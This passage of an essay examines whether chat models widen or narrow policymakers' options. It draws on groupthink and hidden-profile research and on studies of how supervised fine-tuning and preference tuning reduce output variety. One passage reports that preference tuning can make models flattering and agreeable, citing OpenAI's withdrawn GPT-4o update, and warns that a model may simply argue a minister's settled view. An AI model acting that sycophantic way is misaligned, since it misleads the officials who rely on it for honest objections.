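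No ministry should want the untuned model, since it gives three councils in four something useless, but councils can get more variety from a tuned model. Jain and colleagues found that the trade-off between variety and quality was small when they judged both by standards suited to the task. Asking for different viewpoints raised Claude Sonnet 4's variety count from 1.25 to 4.32 out of five, while its quality score fell from 4.85 to 4.24 on a five-point scale.

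The sceptics' better reply is that having more options is not valuable in itself. The narrowing does harm only if a missing option would have worked better for some council than any of the tuned model's eight.

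## The case that models widen what officials consider

People who expect models to widen the range of ideas compare them with the committees that write policy now. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching policy "created overnight by four blokes from the same school" in a Downing Street room, for announcement in the morning. She blames such failures on groupthink and on not consulting the people who would have to deliver the policy. A chat model that offers eight familiar options looks like an improvement on such a group, but whether it is one depends on what groups miss and whether a model can supply it.

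### Janis's theory of groupthink

In 1971, the psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. In the theory, as Aldag and Fuller (1993) describe it in *Beyond Fiasco*, cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not enough to cause it. The risk rises if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical way of deciding, or draws its members from similar backgrounds. Stress also raises the risk, especially when members have recently failed at something or see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

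Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, assume that everyone agrees, and put pressure on anyone who doesn't. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Such a group discusses few options, never reconsiders the ones it rejected, makes little use of experts, and has no plan for failure.

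Janis's main case was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved a landing in Cuba by about 1,400 CIA-trained exiles, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had objected in writing but said little in the meetings, and Robert Kennedy took him aside and told him the president had made up his mind. In Janis's terms, Schlesinger censored himself and Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard. Eighteen months later, much the same group handled the Cuban missile crisis, and Janis judged that they made good decisions.

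Because the same people could decide well or badly, Janis looked for remedies in how a group works. He recommended that the leader ask for objections and withhold their own preferences. Members should discuss the group's thinking with trusted colleagues, invite outside experts to challenge it, split into subgroups from time to time, and hold a "second-chance" meeting after reaching a provisional agreement. A chat model could do some of this work cheaply, especially challenging the group's thinking from outside.

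### How the theory has fared

Janis relied on case studies. Aldag later wrote in The Psychologist that Janis apparently considered experiments and surveys sterile and artificial. But a researcher who looks for symptoms of groupthink only in famous disasters cannot tell whether good decisions have the same symptoms. Aldag and Fuller point out that groups often seek consensus and believe in their decisions, sometimes to their benefit.

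In an experiment published in 1977, Flowers asked student teams what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep discipline. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to keep the discussion open. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members knew one another. Leana found a similar effect of leadership in 1985. But in her study, members of less cohesive groups held back more information, the reverse of what Janis predicted.

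In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little or no support overall for cohesion as a cause of groupthink, fairly consistent support for directive leadership, and some support for poor procedures. Tetlock and colleagues similarly analysed ten historical decisions, including the Bay of Pigs and Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted how strongly it sought agreement far better than cohesion or stress did.

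Aldag and Fuller were harsher, concluding that the full model had little support because no study had tested all of it and none had produced only results that fitted it. They also warned that the leadership finding is close to true by definition, because a leader who closes off discussion will hear fewer alternatives. Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject the theory. The experiments used students and mostly invented problems, so they don't closely resemble the work of a ministry.

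If this limited evidence is right, the friendship between Gilbert's four men mattered less than whether one of them had already decided and whether any procedure made them consider other options. A chat model cannot stop a leader from deciding early, but a rule that officials must ask one for objections before they settle on a policy would at least give them a procedure for considering alternatives.

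### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can overlook a better option even without a domineering leader or a crisis. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. Every member read all the facts in some groups, while in others each member read only some of them, though the group together had them all. The table shows how one of the divided versions worked.

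| | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the group knew between them | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What each member read | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each sheet made B look better than A. But each student had two points in A's favor that nobody else had, so the group could have discovered A's advantage by sharing what they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The students even knew that their colleagues might have facts they lacked.

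Fifteen of the 18 groups whose members had read everything chose A, but only seven of the 38 groups with divided information did. In the version in the table, support for B, the wrong choice, rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. Another version split members between B and C. Stasser and Titus expected the disagreement to draw out the facts about A, but only two of those 17 groups chose A.

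Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a fact known to $n$ people comes up is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, but a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention whatever supports the option they already prefer, which in their experiment was usually the wrong one.

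Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies of this kind in 2012. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later experiment with the same type of task. *Zoom and its Discontents*, a paper on decisions by children's heart specialists, cites the same analysis as finding that teams working through computers shared facts that not everyone had, and made decisions, about as well as teams in one room.

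This research supports the advocates better than groupthink does, but the experimenters designed the task to produce the failure. They decided which facts to hide and defined the "best" candidate as the one with the most favourable facts. Officials choosing between Housing First and supported housing have no predetermined best option, and a hidden fact may favour the one they would have chosen anyway.

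### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence, and named groupthink among the causes. The committee found that analysts, collectors and managers had all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, so they took ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had ways to challenge such assumptions, including devil's advocates and "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but did not use them.

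The committee used the word "groupthink" in hindsight to describe several agencies with thousands of staff, so its report is better evidence of a shared presumption than of Janis's theory. The agencies' estimate also recorded dissent from specialists at the Department of Energy, who doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, but the majority view prevailed.

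A chat model could have written the devil's advocate's case in minutes. But a model trained on what people had published by 2002 would probably have reproduced the same presumption, because many opponents of the war also believed that Iraq still had some of these weapons. The agencies also didn't use the challengers they already had, which suggests that they might not have used a model either, even if it took less effort.

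### What advocates say a model adds

Gilbert worked in the data science team at 10 Downing Street and is now senior director of AI at the Tony Blair Institute. In *Predicting the Future?*, Pignataro (2026) reports an earlier talk in which Gilbert described policy experts dismissing her data models. She concluded that the experts often relied more on confidence than on accuracy.

Gilbert's November 2026 article gives two examples from the Ministry of Justice. The first is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of 2014 that handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without a pilot. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to a single provider, so the ministry was paying for something it couldn't properly measure. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The second is the ministry's April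 2022 instruction to prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert found no polling on whether the public cared, and presumes that the people who decided had not read sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. She admits that no clean study shows the word "resident" reducing reoffending, but argues that officials following a good process would have found the research and weighed it.

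These examples suggest how a model could help officials. Its training text probably covers the research on labels, so it could have given an official a summary within a minute. Gilbert describes ministers' misunderstandings that nobody present has "the standing or incentive to correct", but a model has no career to risk by correcting them. It also produces objections on request, at any hour.

Some experimental evidence suggests that objections on demand are useful, though the objectors were human. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams left to free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the chosen solution harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the hidden facts are harder to uncover. An objection from a model might cause less ill feeling because no colleague made it, but that might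 also make it easier to ignore.

*Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes how RAND, an American research organisation, had a language model play several stakeholders while it drafted a strategy to reduce violent crime. The simulated stakeholders assessed each draft against their main concerns and suggested changes. The model accepted changes that improved the draft's overall fit with the requirements, wrote a new version, and submitted it for another round of review. The idea came from operations research, where programs search for a good solution by making one small improvement after another.

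RAND reports that the result was substantially more detailed, and better aligned with evidence, than the model's response to a simple request for a strategy. It considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion among people, and calls the effort a very small pilot. RAND's fuller paper, *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), calls the effort a first step.

A more detailed strategy does not necessarily contain a wider range of ideas. The procedure refines one proposal instead of producing competing ones, and its test for accepting changes probably favours measures that most stakeholders would tolerate. On rough sleeping, for example, a simulated Treasury official could rule out Housing First in the first round, and the procedure could still produce a very thorough supported housing scheme.

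Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that transcribed a live discussion and used a model to simulate what relevant but absent stakeholders might say. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability, where participants and facilitators found that it sparked new discussions.

*Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, compared two kinds of intervention by an AI assistant. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, discussed two Dutch climate policies in an online chatroom. One policy would require homeowners to improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power in the North Sea. Each group discussed both policies in separate 15-minute sessions, with a different version of the assistant each time, both running on DeepSeek-V4. After every two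 and a half minutes of discussion, the chat froze for 30 seconds while the assistant posted a message.

One version of the assistant used typical profiles that the researchers had created by grouping the answers of more than 12,000 people in a national climate survey. It picked a profile whose views nobody in the chat had expressed, searched a collection of documents for evidence, and posted counterarguments that someone with that profile might make. The other version summarised the discussion and suggested common ground.

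With the missing-views assistant, fewer students moved further in the direction their group already leaned, and most groups ended with a more moderate average position. With the consensus assistant, two of the four groups moved further in their original direction. Students also rated the missing-views assistant higher for balancing the arguments (5.17 versus 3.98) and for reducing the influence of the group's opinion (4.50 versus 3.86). They reported learning more from it, but not more respect or empathy for people who disagreed. The consensus assistant was better at finding common ground.

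Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive because the sample was small and the groups began from different average positions. No group worked without AI, so the experiment cannot show that either assistant works better than an ordinary conversation. It also measured opinions on a policy already proposed, not whether anyone thought of another. A more moderate average might mean that positions narrowed, though more students in the missing-views sessions kept their original view. Much of the variety came from thousands of Dutch survey respondents, not from what DeepSeek-V4 would have suggested on its own.

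None of these trials compared a model with a working policy team, and no published study appears to have done so. RAND's baseline was a plain request to a model, and Delft's was a different assistant. Advocates therefore have evidence that groups search badly and that models can raise objections, but none that officials consider more options with a model than without one.

### What a well-read model leaves out

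Models learn mostly from published text, so officials in the field probably already know much of what models offer, and hearing more of it may not help them. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

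Information that everyone in a group shares can also crowd out what only some members know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* links this failure to people not allowing for how often shared arguments are repeated. An argument that officials hear from three colleagues and then from a model may seem better supported than it is.

The officials in any particular meeting are still unaware of much published knowledge, such as the research on labels that the Ministry of Justice apparently overlooked. In a made-up example, four officials meet, and each has a 0.3 probability of mentioning a relevant fact they know, as before. They also consult a model, which brings up a widely known fact 80% of the time, one from specialist research 50% of the time, and one that hardly anyone has written down 10% of the time.

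| Kind of fact | Chance it comes up without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Widely known, including to all four officials | 76% | 95% |
| Known to one official and hardly written down | 30% | 37% |
| In specialist research that none of the four has read | 0% | 50% |

The model helps most with research that nobody in the room has read. It does little for what one official knows from experience, such as which local landlords refuse tenants who have just left prison. The table also assumes that the meeting is long enough for everything. If officials spend part of it reading the model's output, the 30% could fall, and the group would lose some of the knowledge it could not get elsewhere. The advocates' case is therefore better for a small team working outside its field than for experienced housing officials, who will know most of what a model tells them. (How models' policy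 arguments compare with people's is a separate question, on which there is more direct evidence.)

A useful suggestion still needs someone to support it. In 55 of the 56 groups that reached a decision in Stasser and Titus's experiment, the chosen option had at least one supporter before discussion began. The seven groups that chose A despite their divided information all happened to include at least two members who already favoured A. An option that comes only from a model starts with no supporters. Xia and colleagues suspect that their simulated people had less social influence because they lacked the presence of real group members.

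A model has no career to protect, but preference tuning can still make it too agreeable, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Officials can partly counter this by asking for opposing views, and Jain and colleagues found that such requests greatly increased the number of viewpoints from Claude Sonnet 4. But a minister who has settled on supported housing is more likely to ask for help making the case for it. That recreates directive leadership, the cause of groupthink with the most consistent support in Esser's review, and the model is even less likely than a junior official to object.

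### Better decisions or better justifications

All of this assumes that officials would act on better information if they had it. James Broughel, an economist who studies US regulation, doubts that in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). He argues that agencies' incentives may limit them more than the quality of their information does. He was replying to Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University, who had argued that AI could make bureaucracy easier to scrutinise. Broughel objects that this assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used. If they don't, a more capable agency may produce better-looking justifications for decisions it made for other reasons.

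Gilbert's probation example fits his argument rather well. Probation staff objected to the reform, but the ministry went ahead. A model could have made the same objection more fluently, but the ministry had already received objections.

Broughel's point also makes it harder to measure the range of ideas by counting options. A department that had already chosen supported housing could ask a model for twenty alternatives and a paragraph rejecting each. Its longlist would look broader than earlier ones, and a reader would conclude that the model had widened the department's thinking.

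He fears that AI could weaken outside advice as well. US agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. In a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. Once anyone can generate one, agencies may start to discount them all, and people with real knowledge may stop writing. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fabricated.

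Broughel only predicts this effect, but if he is right, models could give officials more options on paper while cutting them off from people who know things the officials don't. Caputo replies that legislators, courts and the public could also use AI to check agencies' decisions, which would give agencies a reason to use it properly. He agrees that this will probably take legal reform.

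## Whether preference tuning is the cause

Preference tuning may be why chat models give similar answers, because it rewards the answers most people like, but the similarity could also come from earlier training. Before preference tuning, a model learns from a vast amount of published text and, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), from example answers, and it could pick up the options it suggests most often from either. Collecting judgements from different raters could help if raters' tastes are the cause, but it would change much less if the cause is the published text.

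### What the reward and the penalty add up to

RLHF rewards answers that people would like and penalises the chat model for moving away from its starting point. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the tuned model's probability, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training looks for the probabilities that make this expression as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

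The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

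where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's new share is proportional to its old share times an exponential of its reward. The formula also applies to DPO.

Suppose the official asks for one way to reduce rough sleeping, and the starting model divides its answers among four options. The last three columns show each option's share after tuning, for three values of $\beta$.

| Option | Starting share | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
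|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported housing | 40% | 1 | 54% | 85% | 99% |
| Housing First | 30% | 0.5 | 25% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Work with prison leavers | 20% | 0.5 | 16% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Ending the benefit freeze | 10% | 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

At a $\beta$ of 0.25, ending the benefit freeze drops from one answer in ten to about one in 250.

The rewards in this example describe mild preferences. Developers usually turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the gap in reward. A gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer supported housing to Housing First, or odds of 1.65 to 1. Yet the tuned model gives supported housing almost ten times as often as Housing First. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the formula raises the raters' odds to the fourth power, which makes them 7.4 to 1, and multiplies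 the result by the 4 to 3 odds that supported housing had before tuning.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without the penalty, the best solution is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with the penalty, every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak, because a probability of 0.001% would satisfy it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to the reward itself and treats the penalty as only a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully.

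GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go further and argue that collapse is often the result of training that worked, because common settings make a single peak the target of training. They also reject the popular explanation that collapse comes from the direction in which the penalty measures distance. They give two reasons for the peak. First, at a $\beta$ of 0.001, their example of a low setting, the exponential magnifies small differences in reward until effectively one answer remains. Second, equal rewards preserve the starting model's bias towards some answers. If all four options scored 1, their shares would stay at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% whatever the value of $\beta$. The second reason matters for current models because developers also train them on problems where every correct answer earns the same reward.

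The formula describes the model that training would eventually produce, but developers usually stop before then. It shows that preference tuning can drastically narrow a model's answers, but only experiments can measure how much it narrows them in practice.

### Why familiar answers win ties

Raters might prefer supported housing because it works better or because they have read about it more often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the term typicality bias for people's tendency to prefer familiar text. They treat the reward as an answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, with the base model's probability as a stand-in for how familiar the text is:

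$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$$

Putting this into the tuning formula gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If the four options are equally good, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the exponent on the starting share is 3, and the shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. Familiarity alone nearly eliminates the benefit freeze from the answers. This is like lowering the temperature to a third of its original value, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

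To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and compared the helpfulness ratings with how probable two large base models found each text. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. (These figures can't go straight into the housing example, because they depend on the rating scale and on an average probability per token.)

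This is good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but weaker evidence that they favour familiar policies. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and raters can reasonably find the clearer one more helpful. Raters might also mark down an unusual proposal only slightly if it were written in ordinary civil service prose, because much of the text would still be predictable. And the bias pushes a model towards whatever the base model already favoured, so preference tuning would be amplifying a tendency the model already had.

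### How much each stage removes

Early experiments, including Kirk and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, suggested that preference tuning reduces variety. In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found less conceptual diversity after alignment, for example in the colours that models associate with words. But Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF models with SFT models, so their result does not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

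Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect of each training stage using Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers publish a version from each stage. They tested 13 versions, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to contested questions of value. They drew 16 answers per request and scored variety by the distance between the answers' embeddings. In the Think line, which reasons step by step before it answers, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed 62% of the base model's variety. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed another 4 percentage points, and the final round of reinforcement learning restored 4. In the Instruct line, which answers directly, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning removed 38, 23 and 5 points respectively. Both lines ended up with little more than a third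 of the base model's variety.

Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the example answers. The developers trained the Think line on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. For the Instruct line, they took the Think model after SFT and trained it again on examples from a wider mix of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Some of that recovery may come simply from retraining a model that had collapsed. So SFT can widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. When the researchers stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy fell on hard tasks but variety did not return, so the reasoning format was not the cause.

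A third line, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no penalty. When every correct answer earns the same reward, such training does not push a model toward just one of them, and these models kept 93% of the base model's variety. However, some of that variety consisted of mistakes, since only 50% to 61% of their first answers on school mathematics were correct, compared with 93% for Think.

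The same caution applies to the losses in the other lines. On tasks with checkable answers, narrowing among correct answers accounted for between less than 10% of the loss, on one programming test, and 83%, on a test of following instructions. The researchers could not check this for PRISM, the set of contested questions that comes closest to policy, where the Think line lost 78% of its variety. The line's answers still contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of positions or confusion.

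Zhang and colleagues asked Tülu 3 models to continue poems and found that the loss of variety was split more evenly between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning (DPO). At 70 billion parameters, the base model scored 45.4% for variety, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT caused the larger drop, but DPO then cut the remaining score by almost half.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, makes the strongest claim against preference tuning. Liu put 200 questions, many about common misconceptions, to three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr, drew ten answers to each and grouped those with similar wording. The base model's ten answers never all fell into one group. They did on three questions after SFT and on eight after DPO, the preference-tuning stage, and Liu concluded that DPO was the main cause of the narrowing. But the average number of groups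 fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO, so each stage removed about the same amount. Liu's count misses most of this gradual decline because it includes a question only when all ten answers fall into one group.

Another of Liu's measures, the model's uncertainty about the next token, fits the claim better. It fell by about 10% at SFT and by a further 26% at DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, however, the number of groups dropped slightly at SFT and then rose after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest gap was in Qwen3-14B, where 1% of questions had a single group for the base model and 28.5% did for the chat model. Its developers do not publish an SFT-only version, so outsiders can't tell which stage was responsible.

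### What base models already favour

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the answers models favour originate in pretraining. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open questions from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models of two sizes each. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same question was mostly above 0.7, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same as those with the most uniform answers at the end of training. The 0.7 level is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas often score about that high. The small change after SFT is better evidence, but the comparison left out base models, so it cannot show how much variety SFT removed.

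They next tested what SFT can teach. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 that showed how to write a metaphor, none of them about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). On every topic but hope, the model settled on one main image. They then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the model's existing main image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still wrote most often that time was a river.

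Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. That conclusion is too strong, because in their own results the model learned the implausible image for time after five to seven copies. Commercial SFT data contains millions of examples, and if other models wrote them, an idea those models often produce could easily appear more than seven times.

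The researchers also got base models to converge without any training. When asked to complete a sentence about time, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its answers described time as a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 mostly described it as a thief. Answers on other topics converged less. For nostalgia, Qwen3's most common image appeared in only 16% of answers. Metaphors on five topics are a narrow basis for a claim about ideas in general, but the result shows that a base model can strongly favour particular images even when its answers to a different prompt are varied.

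*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler test. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and found the most common answer in each. Parikh then gave the same requests to successive versions of three open models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers that matched the most common answer rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO. In a smaller Olmo, it rose from 25% to 37% and then 43%. In Tülu 3, it rose from 5% to 22% and then fell to 19%.

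Base models are hard to compare with chat models in this way because they may not answer the question, so Parikh also read the probabilities that each base model assigned to a short list of common answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that figure. SFT seems to have concentrated the models' output on answers they already ranked highly.

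The word "serendipity" did not fit this pattern. When asked only to pick a word, the larger Olmo's base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but the SFT version chose it 14% of the time, more often than any other word. DPO then cut this to 7%. In the SFT data, Parikh found examples in which a made-up random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that SFT can make a model favour a particular word and that preference tuning can reduce that bias.

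### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers express the loss of variety. The table gives SFT's loss as a share of the base model's variety, and DPO's as a share of the variety remaining after SFT.

| Study and model | What it measured | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Think 7B | Distance in meaning, 15 tasks | 62% | 11% |
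| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Distance in meaning, 15 tasks | 38% | 37% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Tülu 3 70B | Distance in meaning, poems | 54% | 48% |
| Liu, Zephyr 7B | Groups of similarly worded answers | 7% | 7% |
| Liu, Tülu 3 8B | Groups of similarly worded answers | 5% | Gained 3% (with reinforcement learning) |
| Parikh, Olmo 3.1 32B | Spread of one-word answers | 58% | 15% |
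| Parikh, Olmo 3 7B | Spread of one-word answers | 38% | 20% |
| Parikh, Tülu 3 8B | Spread of one-word answers | 25% | 2% |

The measures differ too much to compare across rows, but within each row DPO never clearly removes more diversity than SFT. The two stages remove similar amounts in three cases, and SFT removes most of what is lost in the rest. Preference tuning therefore contributes to the loss, by an amount that depends on the model and the task, but on this evidence it is seldom the main cause.

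The effect of preference tuning varies by task even within a single model family. DPO halved the remaining variety in Tülu 3's poems but barely changed its one-word answers, though the poems came from a much larger version of the model. One-word answers can't differ in plot or argument, so a test that uses them could miss a narrowing that affects longer texts. Policy options probably fall between the two, since an official can name one in a few words but needs a page to argue for it.

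The measured loss of variety at SFT also depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Parikh sampled base models as plain text completions and warns that part of the difference between base and SFT models comes from learning to answer the prompt. If researchers instead began each base model's reply in the voice of a helpful assistant, as Fortier and colleagues did, the base model would look less varied and SFT would seem to remove less.

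Training data makes it hard to separate the effects of the stages. The examples for Olmo 3's Instruct line came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all of which OpenAI had already preference-tuned. A model trained on their answers may pick up the preferences of OpenAI's raters during SFT. The loss would then appear under SFT in every row of the table even if the preference tuning of OpenAI's models had caused it, and none of these studies can rule that out.

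### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better test would start from several copies of one base model. Researchers would use SFT to train some copies on answers by many human authors and others on answers to the same requests by one or two chat models. Each copy would then go through preference tuning with real judgements, preference tuning with randomly shuffled judgements, or more SFT of the same length. The shuffled version would show how much variety further training removes regardless of what raters like. A final group would skip SFT and go straight to preference tuning.

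The researchers would then repeatedly ask every version, including the base model, for one policy option in the same format. Housing specialists who did not know which version wrote each answer would sort the usable answers into distinct options. Measuring the probabilities each version gives to a fixed list of options, as Parikh did for single words, would reduce the problem of base models that don't follow instructions. If variety fell in versions tuned on real judgements but not in those tuned on shuffled ones, raters' tastes would be the cause. If most of the variety was lost before preference tuning, and only in the copies trained on example answers from chat models, those answers would be the cause.

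Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Parikh proposes one part of it, training an open base model with and without the model-written examples that contain the favoured word. Peter and colleagues' comparison covered post-training as a whole, so an easier first step would be to repeat their question about climate solutions on each published version of Olmo 3.

### What the cause changes for policy drafting

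An official who asks a chat model for options sees the combined effect of every training stage, so the cause of the narrowing matters mainly to whoever chooses or commissions the model. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes most of the narrowing, a ministry would gain little from a model without preference tuning, and new raters who prefer more unusual ideas would help only slightly. The ministry would do better to ask developers which people or models wrote the example answers.

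SFT also offers a simple explanation for similarity between rival products. Preference tuning would push competing models towards the same option only if raters at different firms had similar tastes. SFT could do so if the firms trained on answers from the same few models. Forty councils using several suppliers could then still be relying on models trained on answers from the same source.

If the narrowing comes from pretraining, the options a model favours presumably reflect what people have published, some of which officials have also read. A model that favours supported housing because most reports do may be no narrower than the department that wrote those reports. The model would then miss fewer of the ideas that unaided officials would produce than of those on an ideal list. The options most likely to be left out would be those that people know from practice but have seldom written down.

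Preference tuning could still be a cause of the narrowing, however, even if the model favoured certain ideas before tuning. In the worked example, the starting model already favoured supported housing, but six in ten of its answers suggested one of three other options. After tuning with a $\beta$ of 0.25, only about one in seven did. Officials who ask once would rarely see those options, even though the model can still produce them.

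## Whether similar answers mean the same ideas

An official who gets similar lists from two chat models needs to know whether the lists contain the same options or are only worded alike. Most research on this question relies on embedding similarity scores. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) also uses them, but warns that they cannot distinguish one idea worded in two ways from two different ideas. The best-known finding in the field, by Jiang and colleagues, depends on these scores, and other researchers have challenged what it shows.

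### A hundred requests, fifty answers each

Jiang and colleagues took short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had GPT-4o pick out those that could have many good answers, which left about 26,000. For their main tests, they chose 100 of these and had each model answer every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair.

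Rewording a request made the models' answers only slightly less similar, which matters because forty councils would not all word a request the same way. In one of its smaller experiments, the team paraphrased 30 of the requests and gave every version to 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.78 for answers to different wordings of the same request. The number of possible answers also made little difference: average similarity was 0.80 for requests that at least one human judge thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

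The paper won a best paper award in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). Its lead author is a doctoral student at the school.

### What to compare a score with

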